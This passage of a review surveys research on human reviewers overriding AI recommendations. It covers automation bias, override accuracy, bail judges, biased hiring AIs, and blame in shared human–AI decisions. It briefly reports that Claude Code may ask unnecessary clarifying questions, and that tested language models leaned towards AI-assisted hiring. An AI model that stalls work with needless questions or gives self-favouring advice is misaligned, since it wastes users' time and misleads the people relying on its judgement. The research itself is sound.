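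In another version of the model, people follow the AI more if they see its recommendations more often, because they prefer to decide all their cases in the same way. In an experiment by Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. The judge might have ignored the score to treat both groups consistently, but might rely on it heavily if it appeared in every case. Similarly, a firm that tests an AI ranking on half its promotion decisions could underestimate how much people would follow it if it were used for all of them. Raji and Liu simulated such effects using existing data but did not measure them in people, so their work is a reason to be cautious about pilots but does not show that pilots mislead.

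### Advice that matches a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested automation bias in a different sense, asking whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and attributed it to one or the other. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in this study or a second one.

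This is evidence against the idea that people defer to a recommendation just because a machine produced it. It is only weak evidence against Parasuraman and Manzey's account, because participants had the conflicting evidence in front of them and no other work to distract them. People busy with other tasks might not notice the contradiction.

The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

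A third study, of Dutch civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used an algorithm in a discriminatory way to check childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Selective adherence may therefore depend on how aware reviewers are of the risk of discrimination, or the second study's finding may be less robust than it appeared.

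If reviewers do behave this way, a firm's overall override rate will conceal it. Suppose an AI gives low scores to 20 employees from a majority group and 20 from a minority. A manager investigates and raises eight scores in the first group but only two in the second. She has overridden the AI in a quarter of the cases, which looks conscientious, but the majority employees had four times the chance of a correction. (Whether the corrections were right is a separate matter.)

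### Confidence and expertise

People's confidence in themselves can matter more than their opinion of the AI. In the second of the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues gave 206 participants the same forecasting task but paid them by different rules. Some earned a dollar for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the right answer. Others had to come within five percentiles, and the rest earned more the smaller their average error.

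Participants with the easy target rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for the others. Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups (2.84 and 2.73). Participants with the easy target were clearly less likely to choose the model than people whose pay depended on average error, but the difference from the five-percentile group was borderline. The task had not changed, so an easier standard of success seems to have been enough to make people prefer their own judgement.

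Managers often work to an easy standard. If a firm considers a promotion successful as long as the person does not fail in the post, most promotions will succeed, and the manager will have good reason to feel confident. She may never find out that another candidate would have done much better.

Logg and colleagues found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A firm that chooses reviewers for their experience may therefore be choosing the people most likely to override the AI, at least when they have time to think.

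### Stated confidence and explanations

An AI can report how reliable it is overall or how confident it is in a particular recommendation. On overall reliability, Raji and Liu cite a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues in which people's trust depended on both the system's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. People may therefore still lose trust in a system with a high stated accuracy if they see it make mistakes.

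An overall accuracy figure also does not help a manager decide which recommendations to question. If a system is right about 90% of employees, she still does not know which 20 of the 200 scores are wrong. A confidence level for each employee would be more useful if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence are right. If it is badly calibrated, she may skip the files she most needs to read.

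Agents can also express doubt by stopping to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. A question is harder to overlook than a percentage on a screen because the work waits until the user answers. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

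Explanations could increase or decrease people's reliance on AI advice. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, an explanation should lead them to give it more weight. But an explanation can also reveal a mistake. *Trust and AI weight* cites work by Janssen and colleagues (2020) suggesting that explanations help decision-makers detect an algorithm's incorrect suggestions.

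The average weight people give to AI advice cannot show whether explanations help them tell good advice from bad or only make them rely more on all of it. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a manager gives all its advice a weight of 0.4. With explanations, she gives correct advice a weight of 0.6 and incorrect advice 0.1, so her average rises to 0.5. The average would be the same if the explanations had led her to give all the advice a weight of 0.5, including the mistakes. To know whether explanations helped, researchers need to measure the weight people give to correct and incorrect advice separately.

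### The freedom to adjust

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people use an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Participants chose between using a statistical model and relying only on their own forecasts, and their pay depended on accuracy. If they chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, some could alter each forecast by a limited amount, and others could alter ten of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked.

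| Task and participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could make limited changes |
|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 73–76% |
| States' airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 75–77% |
| Students' test scores, 816 people online | 47% | 68–71% |

In the third experiment, some participants could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles, and others by only two. In the first group 71% chose to use the model, compared with 68% in the second. The difference was not significant, so having some control seemed to matter more than how much.

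Participants also used only part of this control. In the first experiment, those who could move each of the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles moved it by 4.71 on average. People who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's differed from it by 18.66 percentiles. Being allowed to adjust the model's forecasts therefore brought most people's forecasts closer to the model's.

Castelo and colleagues (2019) argued that people rely on algorithms more for objective tasks that require reasoning than for subjective tasks that require emotional ability. This fits Newman and colleagues' finding that people think algorithms overlook qualities such as leadership, and it suggests that managers would accept an AI's sales forecast more readily than its view of who would lead a team well. But in the table, the student and airline tasks, both objective, produced the same 47% among people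 recruited online, while the student task produced only 32% in the laboratory. The participants and their pay differed between those settings, so some of the variation that researchers attribute to tasks may come from who takes part.

In a fourth experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts with a model's help and then learned how well they had done. Some had to accept the model's forecasts, some could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, and some could use them however they liked. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied, more tolerant of the model's errors and more likely to choose to use it again. This qualifies their earlier result, because seeing the model's mistakes put people off it less when they had some control over the output.

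These experiments suggest that letting managers override an AI ranking can make them more comfortable following it, even if the firm meant to encourage independent judgement. The comparison is imperfect because participants could reject the model altogether, while managers usually have to use whatever system their firm has bought. But a manager who moves one name on a list of ten may feel that the decision is hers, even though the AI ranked the other nine.

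## Do overrides make decisions more accurate and less biased?

Overrides usually make decisions less accurate than the AI's recommendations alone, although people still tend to decide more accurately with an AI than without one. The overrides that improve accuracy mostly come from reviewers who have relevant information the AI lacks. There is even less reason to expect overrides to remove bias. In two experiments with nearly 2,000 participants in total, people's choices shifted towards whichever group the AI favoured.

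### When an override helps

Take a decision with only two possible answers, such as whether an employee is ready for promotion. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and *q* the share of its right recommendations that she overrides. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first part counts the right recommendations she leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones she reverses. Compared with following the AI every time, she gains (1 − *a*)*c* and loses *aq*. She improves the decisions only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means more than half of her overrides must be right.

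Suppose a manager reviews an AI's recommendations about 200 employees and overrides half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. If the AI is 80% accurate, it is wrong about 40 employees. She corrects 20 mistakes and makes 16 new ones, so accuracy rises to 82%. If the AI is 95% accurate, it is wrong about ten employees. She corrects five mistakes and makes 19 new ones, so accuracy falls to 88%.

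The manager is equally good at judging recommendations in both cases, but with the better system she has fewer mistakes to catch and more right recommendations to override wrongly. With these values of *c* and *q*, her overrides improve accuracy if the AI is less than about 83% accurate and reduce it if the AI is more accurate than that. To improve on the 95% system while still catching only half its mistakes, she would have to override fewer than five of its 190 right recommendations.

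The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. A firm that thinks it worse to pass over a good employee than to promote an unready one might reasonably accept somewhat lower accuracy if it meant passing over fewer good employees. The formula also doesn't account for how *c* and *q* change with the AI. A manager who knows that a system is very accurate will probably override it less.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe the same relationship in terms of how often the reviewer follows the AI. In their example, the AI is right in seven cases out of ten, and the reviewer follows it in seven. All ten decisions are right if she overrides the three wrong recommendations, but only four are if she overrides three right ones. A reviewer who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and so overrides both at the same rate, will get 58% of decisions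 right on average. Such a reviewer can't expect to beat the AI as long as the AI is right more than half the time.

They also show that a reviewer who overrides too often is bound to do worse than the AI, however good her judgement. The limit is twice the AI's error rate, or 10% of cases for a system that is 95% accurate. The manager in the example overrides 24 of that system's 200 recommendations, or 12%. Even if she had caught all ten of the system's mistakes, her other 14 overrides would have been wrong, and accuracy would have fallen to 93%. A firm with a reasonable estimate of its system's accuracy can check whether a reviewer has exceeded this limit without knowing which overrides were right.

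Final accuracy can rise without any improvement in the reviewer's judgement. Suppose an AI is 70% accurate on yes-or-no decisions, and a manager follows half of its recommendations at random and is right half the time. With one kind of explanation from the AI, she follows only 30% of its recommendations, all of them right. With another, she follows 90%, and all her remaining overrides are wrong. Her accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but the second explanation has only made her defer more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction between what people lose by following an AI too often or too rarely and what they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

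Real reviewers can be this bad at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was about 68% accurate. In one version, participants followed the AI 86% of the time and were right in 61.5% of cases. These figures imply that they overrode about 12% of the wrong recommendations and 15% of the right ones, so overriding the same number at random would have been about as accurate.

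### The average across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

People working with an AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This gap was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a manager does when deciding whom to promote.

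Which comparison matters depends on the firm's alternatives. If it would never let software decide promotions, or the law forbids it, what matters is whether managers do better with the AI than without it, and on average they should. If full automation is a real option, keeping a manager involved lowers accuracy whenever the AI is the more accurate of the two. This second comparison is also demanding, because a firm may not know in advance whether its managers or its software are more accurate.

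The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than both, beating the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations, though it still beat the people by 0.74. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which had the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for both.

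| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI made 27 mistakes per 100 cases, and participants must have corrected at least 17 of them to reach 90% accuracy. In the hotel task, participants' overrides introduced four more mistakes per 100 cases than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis did not test how people chose which recommendations to follow.

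A firm that buys an AI because it is more accurate than its managers may lose part of that advantage when the managers override it. Showing them explanations or the AI's stated confidence may not help much, because on average neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

The experiments varied widely, so their average result is a poor guide to any particular system. They also predate current models. AI has since overtaken people at many tasks, and the meta-analysis suggests that overrides will tend to reduce accuracy in those tasks. It is much less clear whether AI has overtaken people at predicting who will lead a team well.

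### Adjustable recommendations

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested how such control affects accuracy. In an online experiment, 292 people doing a prediction task chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another, equally accurate participant. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to monitor and adjust its recommendation raised their preference for the algorithm by seven percentage points.

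However, their final decisions were less accurate. Participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was far from the truth than when it was nearly right. The two-option formula cannot capture this because it counts all wrong recommendations equally.

Greater use of the algorithm could not have made up for the loss in this experiment, because the algorithm was no more accurate than the person participants could have chosen instead. It might do so in a firm whose software is more accurate than its managers. Suppose that the software's ratings of employees are off by 10 points on average, that managers' adjustments increase this to 11, and that managers who ignore the software are off by 15. If letting managers adjust the ratings raises use of the software from 60% to 67%, the average error still rises, from 12.0 to 12.3 points. But if use rises from 32% to 74%, roughly the increase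 in Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory experiment, the error falls from 13.4 to 12.0 points. A firm that can require managers to use the ratings would get no such gain from letting managers adjust them.

AI advice helps people on average, but in some cases it misleads them. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice affected their judgements, so a reviewer may get a case wrong that she would have got right alone.

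### Managers and judges who override

The evidence from real decisions is not encouraging, although experienced professionals might override more wisely than participants in laboratory experiments, who usually have little experience of the task. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse hires. This pattern alone does not show that the overrides caused the worse hires, because managers filling unpopular posts may have both weaker applicants and more reason to make exceptions.

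Angelova and colleagues' own study examined bail decisions in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges saw the recommendation and could override it for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

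To evaluate these overrides, Angelova and colleagues had to separate each judge's skill from her leniency. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will see more of them reoffend, even if she ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 83% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores.

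Nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, and firms have the same problem with employees they pass over. The researchers could solve it because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so judges saw similar defendants on average. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the misconduct rates of the defendants these judges released to estimate how all defendants below that score would have behaved if released.

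If the algorithm had released the same share of people as each judge did, the misconduct rate among those released would have been 2.4 percentage points lower. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The 2025 journal version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* has the same main results.

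This is stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments, because the decisions were real and the judges did this work regularly. But the study compares the judges with the algorithm alone, not with judges who never saw its recommendations, so the judges might have done still worse without the algorithm.

The skilled judges were also hard to identify. They were similar to the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, though much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. Hoffman and colleagues, by contrast, found that managers who overrode more did worse. Both results can hold if most people's overrides are harmful, so that overriding more makes decisions worse on average, but a few people override just as often and do it well. A firm that capped overrides to improve decisions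 would restrict those few as well.

A firm also could not easily identify its best reviewers from their records. The judges handled about 600 cases each on average, but estimates of each judge's performance were still generally too imprecise to be reliable. A manager who decides ten promotions a year would not make enough decisions in her career for anyone to measure her skill this way.

The judges' bail decisions may look worse than managers' promotion decisions would, because the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A manager may properly want a team with a mixture of skills or someone who will stay for ten years. If the firm measured only later sales, it would count an override that served such an aim as a mistake. The researchers checked whether the judges had other aims by looking separately at different types of misconduct and groups of defendants, and found similar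 results.

### Information the AI lacks

Angelova and colleagues use "private information" to mean anything the reviewer can see but the algorithm does not use. In the bail reports, this included the defendant's residence, a detailed description of the charges, and notes on mental illness. Judges generally decided from these reports before the hearing, so most were not relying on an in-person impression of the defendant.

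The skilled and unskilled judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey about setting bail, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the unskilled judges put far more on demographic factors such as race. Court records also show that the unskilled judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an address in another state.

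More information therefore helps only if the reviewer can tell which parts matter. The unskilled judges also reacted strongly to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. Similarly, a manager whose last promotion ended badly might reject the next good candidate. Angelova and colleagues describe their evidence on the reasons for the judges' performance as suggestive.

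The best-known case of reviewers catching an algorithm's mistakes comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports about children needed a closer look. An algorithm gave them a risk score, but some of its inputs about a family's previous contact with child welfare services were miscalculated. The workers could find the correct information in the data systems and take it into account, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

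These workers' private information was particularly useful because the algorithm was designed to use the family's history but had the wrong version of it. A worker only had to notice that the score did not match the record; she did not have to predict risk better than the algorithm. Checking scores against a reliable record can raise *c* in the formula without raising *q* much, because when a score is correct, the worker finds no discrepancy to act on.

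A promotion manager has good grounds to override a ranking system if she can see from the leave record that it counted six months of parental leave as absence. She has weaker grounds for moving someone down the list because he seemed distracted in a meeting. The system lacks both pieces of information, but only the leave record shows that it made a mistake. The distraction may still be relevant, but she would need to be good at judging such things, and the bail study suggests that most people overestimate how good they are.

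The child-welfare case also shows why an accuracy figure from a system's tests can understate the value of a reviewer. The formula's *a* is the AI's accuracy on the cases it handles in actual use. The manager who overrides half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones lowers accuracy by seven points when the AI is 95% accurate, but raises it by eight if a data fault cuts the AI's accuracy to 70%. A reviewer who does slight harm in normal conditions could therefore still be worth having if faults are common or serious enough.

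### When the AI is biased

A reviewer who can catch an individual mistake may still be unable to see that the AI favours one group. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a European Commission experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a conference paper on the same experiment, gives the details.

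The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither gender nor nationality.

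In 2023, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with help from the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired did more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs only weakly, and they were no more likely to follow the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Instead, the professionals earned no more with an AI than without one, so this experiment did not show the average improvement over people alone that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

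Yet the recommendations changed who was chosen. The professionals somewhat favoured women without an AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Advice that people mostly ignore can still reverse a bias if the few decisions it changes all favour the same group. Suppose that professionals choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman, and the AI changes their minds in only five, each time in favour of the man. They now choose the woman in 47. Those five changes might make little difference to overall accuracy, but they change which group is at a disadvantage.

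The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three conditions. A fair AI therefore did not stop them from favouring people they preferred, and the researchers concluded that the professionals overrode it partly because of these preferences. This resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied. The experiment is a limited model of hiring because few jobs consist of adding numbers. Leaving gender out of the data also doesn't guarantee fairness, because characteristics such as income can partly stand in for gender.

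### Résumés and race

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed a biased AI much more closely. They recruited 528 people in the United States online and gave them four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview, using a job description and the candidates' résumés. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which disguised the purpose of the study and tested whether participants were paying attention.

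Each participant did this four times, once without an AI and three times with simulated recommendations. Some were balanced, some had a moderate racial bias, and some favoured the same group every time. The researchers based the moderate levels on bias they had measured in three real language models. Since participants had to choose three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always picked more from one group than the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

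| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no overall preference without an AI. With a moderately biased AI, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, so their decisions were much more biased than when they worked alone. When the AI was extremely biased, their decisions were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. Participants also tended to follow the AI for low-status jobs.

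Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, said in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". If anything, this understates how readily reviewers accepted bias. When the AI recommended only white candidates, which is about as obvious as bias can be, participants still favoured white candidates about 90% of the time.

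Participants followed the AI's recommendations so closely partly because of the experiment's design. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could let the AI break the tie without choosing someone worse. The experiment shows how people choose between similarly qualified candidates, which is a fairly common situation near the cut-off for an interview or a promotion, but not whether they would follow a biased AI that recommended someone clearly worse.

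Ordinary overrides do little to correct bias. If an AI favours white candidates in 74% of equally matched cases and a manager reverses a random tenth of its recommendations, the share falls only to 69%. To reach 50%, she would have to reverse about a third of the recommendations that favour white candidates and none of the others. She is unlikely to do that if she sees one case at a time, because each recommendation looks reasonable by itself.

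Distrusting the AI did not fully protect people from its influence. Participants who said its recommendations were poor were still 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI always recommended candidates of other races. Hiring experience did not significantly change the results, though most participants had little. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. The researchers present this as a trend, because none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

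Wilson and colleagues' online participants followed the AI much more readily than the European professionals did. One likely reason is that the professionals compared applicants with different education, income and interview scores, which gave them other grounds for choosing. The professionals also knew each AI's preferences and had a financial reason to choose well. The online participants had less than a minute per résumé and did not know the study was about bias. The professionals' behaviour may be a better guide to firms that explain their systems carefully, and the online participants' behaviour to firms where managers hurry through a list. Both groups' choices still shifted towards the AI's bias.

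A manager might check a recommendation by asking a general-purpose chatbot for a second opinion, but the chatbot may itself be biased. *BiasLab* (2026), which tested language models and not human reviewers, found that all the models leaned towards AI-assisted hiring. It advises organisations not to rely on a model's answers when deciding whether to adopt such systems. If two models share a bias, their agreement is weak evidence that the recommendation is fair, and it may make the manager more confident in the recommendation than she should be.

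## Who is blamed when a shared decision goes wrong?

When a person and an AI both contribute to a mistake, observers tend to blame the person more than the machine. In medical cases, they also judge a physician more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice than for following it, at least when the advice was conventional.

These findings bear on three claims about responsibility in hybrid decisions. The first is that nobody is responsible, because nobody controls or foresees what the AI will produce. The second is that the nearest person is held responsible, though they may have had little control over the result. The third, more cynical claim is that managers can use the system to avoid blame for decisions they wanted anyway.

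### Does responsibility disappear?

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains the argument, we normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products, but a learning machine can behave in ways its manufacturer could not foresee. It seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. If so, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. The same reasoning applies to today's AI agents, because users can't predict exactly what an agent will do even if they wrote its instructions.

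Suppose a promotion system has learned from old appraisals to give lower scores to people who have taken career breaks. The developer never wrote that rule, the firm did not know about it, and the manager saw only the scores. Each can truthfully say that they did not choose to penalise career breaks.

Whether they could have foreseen the harm depends on how precisely we describe it. If tests show that the system misjudges about 5% of employees, the firm can predict that about ten of its 200 employees will be misjudged, but not which ones. We ordinarily hold people responsible for risks they knowingly take, even when they can't tell who will be hurt. The argument is therefore strongest for kinds of error that nobody had reason to look for, and weaker for a bias against career breaks, which the firm had reason to look for.

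*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides philosophers writing about the gap into "fatalists", who think it cannot be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. Others take positions in between. Goetze argues for vicarious responsibility, in which people answer for harm done by something closely connected with them, much as a dog's owner might apologise and pay for a bite. Tigard emphasises responsibility for correcting things afterwards. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes Champagne and Tonkens's suggestion that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for military robots. Some makers of self-driving cars have similarly pledged to accept responsibility for accidents. A firm could name a director to answer for every promotion its system influences.

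These replies concern who ought to take responsibility. The responsibility gap has less support as a description of how people react. *The Accountability Horizon* cites research by Noh in which lay people distributed responsibility across the humans and AI involved. That doesn't refute Matthias, since people may blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

### The nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators are often blamed for failures over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of her main examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

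The aircraft was an Airbus A330, whose computers normally override any pilot action that would make it unsafe to fly. More than an hour and a half into the flight, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so the aircraft switched to a mode in which the pilots had primary control and the computers no longer prevented a stall. Alarms sounded for the change and then for a deviation from the planned altitude. One of the junior pilots, probably in a panic, pulled back on the stick to climb.

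A stall warning sounded. The correct response was to point the nose down and gain speed, but the junior pilot at the controls kept pulling back. The other junior pilot tried to take over, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its own reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever one of the pilots lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Wrongly raising the nose silenced it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

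The official investigation listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's actions among the causes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. A typical CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

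The case is good evidence that people can be blamed out of proportion to the control they had. The blame still had some basis, because the pilots made a serious mistake and Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. She chose her examples to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common such blame is.

She gives a counterexample herself: the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians had typed commands in an unusual way, but the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Unlike the pilots, the technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' complaints of pain. The accidents also did not become public until nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of investigation had already traced the fault to the software.

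If those differences matter, a promotion manager is more likely to be blamed than she might expect. The employee's leave record is easy to check, so it will seem afterwards that she could have noticed the score was wrong. She may also have to defend the decision long before anyone examines the software.

### When both make a mistake

Experiments can test whether people excuse a machine when a human is present. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Cars with shared control had a main driver and a standby driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, and the researchers combined these ratings into scores out of 100. The machine's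 score covered both the car and the company that made it.

In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into a pedestrian. People put most of the blame on the driver who swerved, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. The standby driver's mistake resembles that of a manager who overrides a correct recommendation.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. This resembles a manager approving a bad recommendation. People blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in each of the first two studies. The second study also included a fully automated car that made the same mistake with no human driver. Adding a standby human who failed to step in reduced the blame on the car and its maker by about 16 points, from 75.6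 to 59.5.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so a belief that the machine was less capable does not seem to explain why people excused it.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The human's extra blame was 3.6 points in the third study, where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and 10.7 in the fourth, but only 2.6 in the fifth, which had the most participants (2,000). Findings about a standby driver who fails to brake may also not apply to a promotion manager. Observers might blame her less if they knew that she had one afternoon to check 200 files. The first three studies did not vary how much time the standby driver had.

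Real crashes have followed a similar pattern. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, and the safety driver had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. A county prosecutor later cleared Uber of criminal liability.

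TRT World's *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist* describes a 2019 crash near Los Angeles in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. The victims' families sued both him and Tesla. A driver can therefore be the only one punished, while the manufacturer may still have to pay compensation.

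### Following the AI and rejecting it

Malpractice experiments are closer to a reviewer's choice, because the physician can accept or reject an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to act as potential jurors in a case about ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version.

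Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. The table gives the average ratings by year of collection.

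| AI recommended | Physician | Patient received | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | accepted | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | rejected | Nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose | accepted | Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | rejected | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

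In 2020, physicians who followed the AI's recommendation scored 1.22 points higher than those who gave the same dose against it, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose added another 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it.

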